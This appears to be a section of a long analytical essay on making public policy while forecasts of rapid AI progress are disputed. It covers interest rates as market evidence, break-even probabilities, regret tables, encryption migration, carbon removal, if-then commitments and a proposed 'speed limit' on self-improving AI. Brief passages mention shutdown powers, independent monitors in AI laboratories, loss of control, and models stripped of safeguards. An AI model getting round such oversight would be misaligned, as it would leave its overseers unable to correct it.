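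Sceptics have reputations at stake. An academic who has spent years telling the public that AI is overhyped would be embarrassed to announce a short timeline, just as a safety researcher would be embarrassed to announce that the danger had passed. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a research programme around AI being a normal technology. Their argument is no weaker for that, but a planner could check whether sceptics changed their estimates after AI passed milestones much sooner than they had expected. The planner should also check whether believers changed theirs when a date they had predicted passed without the expected advance.

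Dickens puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50 percent and admits that reading the experts' median of 3 percent didn't change his mind. He assumes that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem. Sempere replies that they may disagree with how Dickens frames it. There is no way to score either of them, so their confidence is evidence only of what each already believed.

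### Interest rates as a check

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might be a better guide than anyone's stated opinion. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now, which makes savings scarcer and raises the rates borrowers have to pay. Share prices are harder to interpret, since fast growth might raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

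The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, including the chance that they die, g is expected growth in consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as 30 percent growth. If everyone were certain of that growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

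Actual rates have been nowhere near that. Chow and colleagues pointed out that in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4 percent. They concluded that investors didn't assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction over the next 30 to 50 years. By 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range.

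But how high a probability does such a rate exclude? Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 30 percent after ten. Using the same ρ and σ, the 30-year rate would be roughly:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to people who have become extremely rich by then. A 20 percent chance of that happening therefore lowers the bond's price by only about 20 percent, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate over 30 years. A similar chance of extinction would have much the same effect. Low rates are thus strong evidence that investors aren't *sure* of a transformation, but poor evidence that they think it has less than a one-in-five chance. Halperin concedes that even 5 percent growth, a milder outcome,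 would be hard to detect from interest rates.

Critics also dispute the direction of the effect. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could create goods so much better than today's, such as a cure for ageing, that a dollar becomes more useful in the future, which is a reason to save. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra spending without reversing it, so a low rate is still evidence, though weaker.

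Another objection is that an investor who foresees the transformation can't easily profit from it, because the winnings may arrive when money hardly matters. Interest rates would then move only once millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. This objection is slightly overstated, because the investor could sell at a profit earlier if others came to share the same view, but the trade would then be a bet on other people's opinions as well as on AI.

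Economist Caleb Maresca got opposite results for AI's effect on interest rates in two papers described by Blockworks. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect AI to replace labour compete to own a share of its future earnings, which pushes rates up. In the later paper, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In June 2026 projections from the Bank for International Settlements, rates rise if AI lifts growth lastingly, but eventually fall below their old level if displaced workers can't afford what the machines produce.

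Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made the simple theory harder to apply. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields *fell* by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for general AI. Around the other 13, it was small and statistically insignificant.

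Under a standard model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth reduction would total about 1.5 points, most of the growth that Americans normally expect. Investors are unlikely to have drawn that conclusion from a series of impressive products, so the model is probably missing something. The fall itself could be partly due to chance, though it held up when Andrews and Farboodi removed individual releases and controlled for other economic news.

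The government's own finances may be what is missing. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. American government debt then becomes safer, and investors accept a lower yield on it. The three authors calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If so, falling yields could be a sign of optimism about AI. But Andrews and Farboodi report that a related study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones.

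The recent rise in real rates is also poor evidence that investors have come to share the AI companies' view. The natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found no sign that AI caused this rise, which they call a puzzle. Their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases, though investors may absorb news about AI more gradually than such windows can capture.

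To get a probability from the 2.75 percent rate, a planner would need to know what the rate would have been without AI. If it would still have been 2.75 percent, investors give the jump in growth no chance. If it would have been 2 percent, the calculation behind the table implies a chance of about 20 percent. Economists can't yet explain a full percentage point of the change since 2020, so they can't tell which case is right.

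## Choosing policy while the premise is unsettled

Officials who disagree about the probability of the premise may still agree on what to do. For many policies, they only need to know whether the probability is above a certain level, and people with very different views of AI can agree on that.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a programme costs 2 and prevents a loss of 25 if the premise holds, but achieves nothing if it fails. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of euros.) With p for the probability of the premise, the programme is worth its cost if

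p × 25 > 2, or p > 2/25 = 8 percent

This is the *break-even probability*. A forecaster who gives the premise a 5 percent chance would reject the programme and one who gives it 40 percent would accept it, so they have to keep debating AI.

Now suppose that the programme also brings a benefit of 1 if the premise fails. A scheme to retrain office workers, for example, would still help people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. The condition becomes

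p × 25 + (1 − p) × 1 > 2, or p > (2 − 1) / (25 − 1) ≈ 4 percent

The first forecaster now expects a benefit of 2.2 and the second expects 10.6. Both benefits exceed the cost of 2, so the two can agree to start the programme. They would probably still disagree about making it five times as large.

With C for the cost, L for the loss averted and B for the benefit if the premise fails, the general formula is

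p* = (C − B) / (L − B)

If B is at least as large as C, the policy is worth adopting whatever the probability, as with the grid planner's worn-out transformers. Redesigning a policy can therefore help more than improving the forecast. If the retraining scheme's benefit without the premise rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. Making that change is probably easier than persuading a sceptic to double an estimate.

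The estimate of L is often the weak point. If retraining prevents only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 4 percent to 19 percent, and the two forecasters disagree again. Economists in the 2026 survey differed more about how capable AI would affect growth than about whether it would arrive, so a ministry should expect its estimate of the loss to be at least as uncertain as its estimate for the premise.

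### Where expected value misleads

The formula treats every decision as now or never. Suppose the grid planner's gas plant costs 10 and is worth 60 if the AI boom comes, which the planner thinks has a 20 percent chance. The expected gain is 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2, so the plant passes the test. But suppose the planner will know in two years whether the boom is coming, and that a two-year delay would cause shortages costing 10 if it does. The expected gain from waiting is

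0.2 × (60 − 10 − 10) = 8

Waiting is better because in four cases out of five the planner never builds the plant. Economists call the advantage of waiting *option value*. It is a reason to delay when an action is hard to undo, but a reason to act early when the harm from inaction is hard to undo. For example, no government can recall the copies of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a company has published them, so a ministry that wants to study the risks has to do so before publication.

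Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. A yearly gamble with a 99 percent chance of making a country 5 percent richer and a 1 percent chance of destroying it has an average gain of about 4 percent. But after a hundred such gambles, the chance that the country still exists is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. It is reasonable to pay more than the expected loss to avoid this kind of risk, as people do when they insure a house.

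People can abuse that principle. If the loss is 2 million instead of 25, a programme costing 2 breaks even at a probability of one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million premise from a one-in-a-billion one. The calculation then no longer tests anything, because people could justify any programme by positing a large enough loss.

A third problem is that a sum of costs and benefits leaves out who pays. A data centre might bring a country 3 and cost it 2 while one town bears the whole cost through higher electricity bills. The government could compensate the town, but it should then count the difficulty of doing so as a cost.

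### Policies that survive several futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described *robust decision making*, a way to choose a policy without the usual first step of settling on a forecast. Analysts start with several candidate policies and use a computer model to test each under many combinations of assumptions, looking for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to guard against those failures and test it again. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

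One way to measure this is *regret*, the amount by which a policy does worse in a given future than the best available policy would have done. The table shows the grid planner's total costs, including shortages, with the regret in brackets. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | AI stays as useful as now | Some growth | AI boom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 0 (0) | 12 (6) | 40 (30) | 30 |
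| Buy land and permits, build later if needed | 2 (2) | 6 (0) | 14 (4) | 4 |
| Order the plant now | 10 (10) | 8 (2) | 10 (0) | 10 |

Buying the land never costs more than 4 above the best choice. Even a planner who prefers expected values would often choose it. If only the first and last futures are possible, and p is the chance of the boom, the expected costs are 40p for doing nothing, 2 + 12p for the land and 10 for the plant. The land is cheapest for any p between about 7 and 67 percent, so people who disagree widely about AI could still agree to buy it.

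Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried their method on balancing economic growth against pollution over a century. Policies that fixed the pace of environmental improvement in advance did badly in some futures. A more robust policy set a near-term target but relaxed it if the cost proved too high.

The method still depends partly on probability, because somebody has to choose which futures get a column. Suppose a colleague adds a future in which the boom comes so suddenly that there is no time to build, and buying the land has a regret of 50. Ordering the plant now becomes the safest option. The only good reason to leave that column out is that the future seems too unlikely, which is a judgement about probability. Still, the planner's colleagues now have a specific question to argue about, which is how fast the demand could arrive.

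### Retraining, basic income and resilience

The economists' survey tested actual policies in a similar way. Karger and colleagues asked what each of six proposals would do by 2030 if the country adopted it on its own, first under the economists' ordinary expectations and then in the rapid scenario. These are the median effects for three of them, in percentage points:

| | Participation, ordinary / rapid | Annual growth, ordinary / rapid | Economists in favour |
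|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.5 / +1 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 71.8% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% |
| Universal basic income | −2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 37.4% |

The retraining scheme, funded by a small payroll tax, would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years, plus careers advice and help with moving. The basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month out of a 15 percent sales tax. Judging by the survey's two measures, a government could choose retraining over a basic income without deciding what it thinks about AI.

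But a policy can help in both futures and still be much too small in one of them. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent by 2030. Karger and colleagues calculate that the one percentage point retraining adds is about 2.76 million people, less than a third of that fall. Several economists doubted that any labour policy could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could retrain.

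The two measures also suit some policies better than others. A basic income is meant to support people rather than raise participation, and if millions of jobs disappear, the people who held them will need money whether or not they are looking for work. Most of the economists supported better unemployment insurance even though they expected it to have no effect on either measure. Only 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee, though the economists expected it to raise participation more than any other proposal. They clearly considered other things too, and a ministry that added a row for household income after a job loss might rank the policies differently.

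Besides the survey's forecasts, Karger and colleagues cite direct evidence from a study of wage insurance in an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. The programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. The economists forecast that the unemployment package, which included wage insurance, would have no effect on participation or growth, so a policy can apparently greatly help the people in it without changing the national figures.

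Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour policies that would work in several possible futures. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from backups within a day is better protected against attacks by AI agents or human criminals, and against a burst pipe. Much of the benefit remains even if the premise is false, so the policy can be worth adopting even if the premise has a low probability of being true.

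Resilience works only against damage that people can recover from. It would be a poor answer to a permanent loss of control over AI, which is what the most worried forecasters fear. Those forecasters could accept every measure Kapoor and colleagues propose and still want limits on AI development.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Governments already act on the premise that a quantum computer may one day break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, though nobody has built one large enough. Messages sent today are at risk because a spy can record them and read them once such a machine exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

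The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has a problem:

X + Y > Z

Here X is the number of years the information has to stay secret, Y is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs 6 years to replace its systems, and someone can break the current encryption in 15 years. Then X + Y is 26, which is more than 15. Records the hospital sends today will become readable 5 years too early, and those it sends just before the changeover 11 years too early. If a shop also needs 6 years to replace its systems but its payment data matters for only one year, X + Y is 7, so it could delay for several years without harm.

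Nobody knows Z, but the test also works with probabilities. If the chance of a breakthrough is 3 percent each year (an invented figure), the hospital has a 55 percent chance of exposing some records too early and the shop a 19 percent chance. The hospital should start now under almost any forecast, so it would gain little from commissioning a better one.

These are some current deadlines, from Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026):

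| Organisation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems, new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 (previously 2035) |
| Japanese government agencies | 2035, in principle |

The American government cut Y from about nine years to four by making its deadline earlier. A quantum computer would now have to arrive before 2040 to expose secrets that must last ten years, compared with 2045 under the old deadline.

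In December 2026 the migration became urgent, mainly because of discoveries by AI companies rather than progress in quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up, after AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some of the encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* reports that, according to the companies, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-safe standards. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

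Anthropic's AI had also found an attack on the mathematics behind those new standards. Otto links the NSA's advice to this attack, but the companies say the two are unrelated. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. The group recommends continuing the migration, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly.

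This is close to what Lempert, Popper and Bankes would advise. A combined scheme protects the hospital if either the old or the new encryption fails, because an attacker has to break both. Organisations that moved early because they feared quantum computers should also have some protection against whatever the AI companies found. Those that delayed may now own equipment they can't upgrade, a danger the NSA also warned about.

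The quantum computing precedent makes AI policy look a little easier than it is. Since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published the method, cryptographers have known which kinds of encryption a quantum computer would break, and they now have tested replacements. Labour ministries have no equally tested response to AI disrupting the job market. The cost of replacing the encryption is also fairly clear. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. If the move prevented a loss of $100 billion (an invented figure), it would break even if the probability of that loss were about 7 percent.

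### Counting on carbon removal

In climate policy, the disputed premise concerned a technology that would *help*. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published hundreds of pathways for future emissions. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2 degrees. Of these, 344 assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale, mostly by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. Pathways in the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5 degrees included removals of 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century.

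Anderson and Glen Peters called this assumption "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). They argued that the prospect of cheap removal in the distant future makes expensive cuts today look unnecessary. If the technology then fails, the emissions will already be in the air, and the people who had the least say will suffer most from them.

The break-even formula shows how sure a government should be before it relies on a helpful premise. Suppose that deep cuts now cost 10. Waiting for removal costs 5 if the technology works and 40 if it doesn't. (These are invented too.) With q for the chance that it works, waiting is cheaper only if

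5q + 40(1 − q) < 10, or q > 86 percent

A programme to prepare for harmful AI could be worth its cost even if the probability were only 4 percent. Here a government would need to be nearly certain of the premise before acting on it, because acting means giving up its protection.

Modellers have a good defence for relying on carbon removal. They were looking for the cheapest ways to meet a target that governments had chosen, and many of their models could not meet it without removal. They offered the pathways as scenarios and did not claim that the technology would arrive. Any realistic plan also needs some removal, since nobody knows how to eliminate all the emissions from farming and aviation. But this defence of the modelling doesn't excuse a government that adopts a pathway's gentle early cuts without paying to develop the removal that made them possible. Progress on removal has also been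 much slower than forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected.

### AI in official forecasts

A finance ministry would repeat the mistake if it counted on growth from AI to pay off its debts. Official forecasters have mostly been careful. In early 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, allowed for AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. In November 2025, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, allowed for a boost of about 0.2 points by 2030 but lowered its estimate of overall productivity growth.

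Official forecasts are also cautious and give little weight to the premise of rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues point out that the CBO expects labour force participation of about 62.2 percent in 2050. The median forecast among surveyed economists was about four percentage points lower, even without assuming rapid progress.

A small adjustment may be right for a baseline, because the CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. But a middle forecast can leave out a serious risk. If a treasury has an 80 percent chance of unchanged tax receipts and a 20 percent chance of a 30 percent fall, the median forecast is no change. The treasury needs a separate stress case for the fall, with its own plan.

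Official stress cases have mainly concerned the opposite danger, that investors have expected too much from AI. In November 2025 the OBR examined how a fall of about 35 percent in share prices would affect the public finances. A year later, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank also noted that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. These exercises are sensible, and looked more so after AI shares fell that autumn, but they cover cases in which the premise proves false or comes true late.

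A stress case in which AI succeeds would have to account for income shifting from wages to profits. The economists expected workers to receive 50 percent of American output in 2050 on ordinary expectations and 45 percent in the rapid scenario. If the government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of everything else (both rates are invented), its revenue falls from 22.5 to 21.75 percent of output. But the economy in the rapid scenario is 25 percent larger, so total revenue is about 21 percent higher. On these assumptions, the government has no long-run revenue crisis. It could still have one in the first few years if wages fall before growth picks up, so a stress case should cover that period.

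### Acting when a signal appears

A government can also decide now what it will do later if certain evidence appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes this approach for AI developers. A developer might promise that if a model becomes able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong protection against misuse and theft. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away can sign the same promise as someone who expects it next year, because the promise requires very little until the ability appears.

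Governments have long used such triggers. Since 1970, a United States programme has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. It works because the statistics are published regularly, the people who compile them have no stake in the result, and the payments are arranged in advance. A trigger for AI would need the same things, and von der Leyen's "human reasoning" would be too vague to serve as one.

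The obvious objection is that the signal may come too late. Suppose a government wants new rules in force by the time AI can do month-long software tasks, a time horizon of 160 hours, and that passing a law takes 18 months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times while parliament deliberates. The trigger would have to be

160 / 2⁵ = 5 hours

which the best models passed long ago. If parliament passes the law in advance and officials need only a month to apply it, they can wait until the horizon is about 130 hours. Most of the problem therefore comes from the 18 months, which a government can do something about.

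Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people in AI safety gave up on legislation that November because AI that can build its own successor might arrive as early as the following summer. The three writers call this premature. California had just published proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A shutdown power is useful on a short timeline because the slow work of establishing it is done before the emergency begins.

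A law passed in advance, to take effect when a warning sign appears, can't help if the damage comes first. By the time someone demonstrates a code-breaking machine, spies may have been storing encrypted messages for twenty years. Such triggers work much better for problems that grow visibly, such as unemployment, than for thefts or sudden failures.

### A threshold met on expectation

Another way to avoid being late is to act on a forecast of the signal. Anthropic's safety policy allows this, because its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. The company's declaration in November 2026 relied on expecting the speed-up. METR's estimate of the company's pace was only five days old and very uncertain, so waiting for firm proof could have taken months, and the pace might have risen further in that time.

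The disadvantage is that the company bound by the rule also makes the forecast. In this case the announcement imposed obligations on Anthropic, which is a reason to believe it. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its AI will soon speed up its own research. It would be more worrying if a company under commercial pressure decided that it no longer expected the speed-up. A safer rule would let a company's expectation activate the safeguards but require outside evaluators to agree before the company could lift them.

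In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

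His speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Its effect depends on how strong the feedback loop is. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. Suppose that every doubling needs a new model, and that no progress happens during the wait:

| Wait after each model | Time for nine doublings |
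|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| 14 days | 21 months |
| 60 days | 35 months |
| 90 days | 44 months |

These are upper limits, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. Even so, the calculation supports Amodei's claim that a short delay can stop the process from "accelerating out of control". Without a wait, the equation produces infinitely many doublings within 19 months, which is impossible if a fixed wait follows each model.

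The policy also has an unusual advantage when people disagree about the premise. If new models contribute little to research, a company loses little by not using them for three months. It loses a lot only if the models are very good at research, which is when Amodei thinks the wait is necessary. People who doubt the feedback loop should therefore expect the wait to do little harm, though they may also see little point in it.

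Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes to commercial pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had occurred, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those fixes would be useful even if AI never automates its own research. But a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't, so Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

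David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He wrote that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. As a hypothetical example, an audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.025 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

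The objection is strong against rules that cover every model, but much weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier companies. Legislators can also exempt small firms from the other rules. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its strictest requirements only to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exemption leaves a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

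Others distrust Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), who worries far more about AI than Sacks does, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A government could answer both objections by setting the waiting period itself and having outside evaluators check it.

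According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather discipline the companies through product liability. An advantage of this approach is that it requires no forecasts, since a company pays only for harm it has caused. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. His position is stronger where losses could be ruinous. A court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such losses.
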